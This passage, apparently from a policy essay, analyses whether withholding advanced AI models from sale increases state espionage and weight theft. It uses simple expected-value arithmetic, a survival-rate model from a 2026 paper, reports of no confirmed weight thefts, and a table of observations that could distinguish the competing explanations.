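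There is little sign so far that American restraint has led Chinese developers to slow down. Congressman Ro Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American developers in slowing work on more advanced systems, and none had answered by his deadline of 22 September, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. But companies may have many reasons not to answer a foreign politician, and their silence doesn't show what Chinese intelligence officers think of the American pauses.

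### What release gives away

Even if selling a model reduces espionage, it does so by giving rivals part of what they want. A developer that fears a rival therefore should not necessarily sell the model.

In the calculation of a rival's best effort, withholding a model reduces the rival's average gain only if the developer also guards the model better. If the model is on sale, the rival gets 60 of the model's 100 units of value by distillation and has a 50% chance of stealing the other 40, for an average of 80. If the developer withholds the model but leaves its defences unchanged, the rival has an 80% chance of stealing all 100, which also averages 80. The rival spies more than twice as hard in the second case for the same average gain, so in this calculation the amount of spying is a poor measure of what the rival gains. Better defences cut the chance of stealing the withheld model to 50%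 and the average gain to 50.

Some companies favour wider release for other reasons. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter arguing that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories also claimed that open weights can strengthen safety and cybersecurity (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). They have a commercial interest in this position. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Their claim about security could still be true, because a foreign intelligence service has more ways to obtain something similar to a withheld model than defenders who are denied access to it.

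### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns that idea into a mathematical model. It assumes that sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a constant rate *λ*_S per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate *λ*_D, so the average wait for each group is 1/*λ* years. Each rate adds together every possible route, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and foreign models.

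Commey sets *λ*_S at 0.95 and *λ*_D at 0.70 for illustration, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. The chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*). After one year, that chance is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so publishing the weights at the start would have helped more defenders than adversaries.

Restriction therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever *λ*_S is larger than *λ*_D. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Nobody can recall open weights, and they also reach casual attackers who would never have found a substitute.

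The paper compares four policies by their total benefits and harms. With its illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and then publish the weights with safeguards after 1.72 years. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
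| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of values tested and are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3% when he widened it.

The model also shows that an increase in espionage is most harmful when the developer is far ahead and has closed off almost every other route. Suppose theft contributes 0.1 to the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 a year, and withholding triples theft's contribution to 0.3. The average wait falls by only about two months, from 12.6 to 10.4, because the adversaries had so many other routes. If their total rate were only 0.2, the same increase in theft would cut the wait from five years to two and a half.

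However, Commey's model cannot show whether withholding causes more theft. Its "controlled access" category includes models that customers use through an API, so the model mainly compares closed weights with open ones. Adversaries in the model try harder when a capability is worth more to them, but Commey leaves for future work how their effort changes as restrictions tighten. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless and that actors obtain substitutes independently, although a thief who published one stolen file would give everyone a substitute at once.

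### No confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, and the events of 2026 do not appear to have changed that. The report does note other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems.

At the end of September, Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get their model weights, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately comment. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, but she does not name any. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report does not list weight theft among its five main findings, but it is about Chinese open-weight models and has a classified annex.

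A lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A thief may go unnoticed, a company that notices may keep quiet, and a government may want to watch the thief before saying anything. Suppose there was a 20% chance that somebody had stolen a leading model's weights by now, and a 25% chance that such a theft would have become public. Hearing nothing lowers the first figure only to about 16%:

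(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

Silence is even less useful for deciding whether withholding raises the risk of theft. Suppose the chance of a theft is 5% if withholding has no effect and 15% if it triples the risk. With the same 25% chance of publicity, the chance of hearing nothing is 98.75% in the first case and 96.25% in the second. Hearing nothing should therefore shift the estimate of someone who thought the two cases equally likely by less than one percentage point.

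A lack of arrests doesn't show that spies are hard at work either. Some people treat it as a sign of the spies' skill, but there would also be no arrests if nobody was spying. Even a known failure, such as Line X's failure to get a supercomputer design, gives little indication of how hard the spies tried.

Dean reports that an anonymous poll at AI security workshops found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The poll shows how little security professionals trust current defences. It did not separate withheld models from those on sale, so it does not help determine whether withholding or capability draws espionage.

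### How to tell the explanations apart

Better evidence would come from cases in which a model's availability changes but its capability does not, or the reverse.

| Observation | If withholding increases spying | If only capability matters |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws a model from sale | Attempts to steal its weights rise | No change |
| A developer puts a withheld model on sale | Attempts fall | No change |
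| A rival learns what a model can do weeks before the developer decides to withhold it | Attempts rise again after the decision | Attempts rise only when the rival learns of the capability |
| Two developers have equally capable models, and only one sells its model | More attempts against the one that withholds | About the same against both |
| A defector brings out a service's collection requirements | Orders are linked to failed purchases or lost access | Orders depend on what the model can do |

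The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was something like the first case, but Fable had been on sale for only three days and was back within months. An intelligence service that takes a year to prepare an operation would hardly have had time to respond. The shutdown also drew worldwide attention to both models, which could have increased spying by itself.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a developer withholds a model would be misleading even in a case that covered a longer period, because attacks were already increasing. The Cipher Brief cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hacking linked to China rose by 150% in 2024, well before any developer restricted a model like Mythos. Researchers would need counts from other developers to estimate that trend, and would have to check whether the spies had moved from one company to another.

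An intelligence service's collection requirements would be the most direct evidence, since they record what the service wants and sometimes why, but they may take decades to become public. Developers could provide evidence sooner if they answered Khanna with the date of each attempt and the model the intruder was after. Their answers would still leave out undetected attempts. A developer also tends to watch its systems more closely once it decides to withhold a model, so it would record more attempts even if nobody was trying harder.
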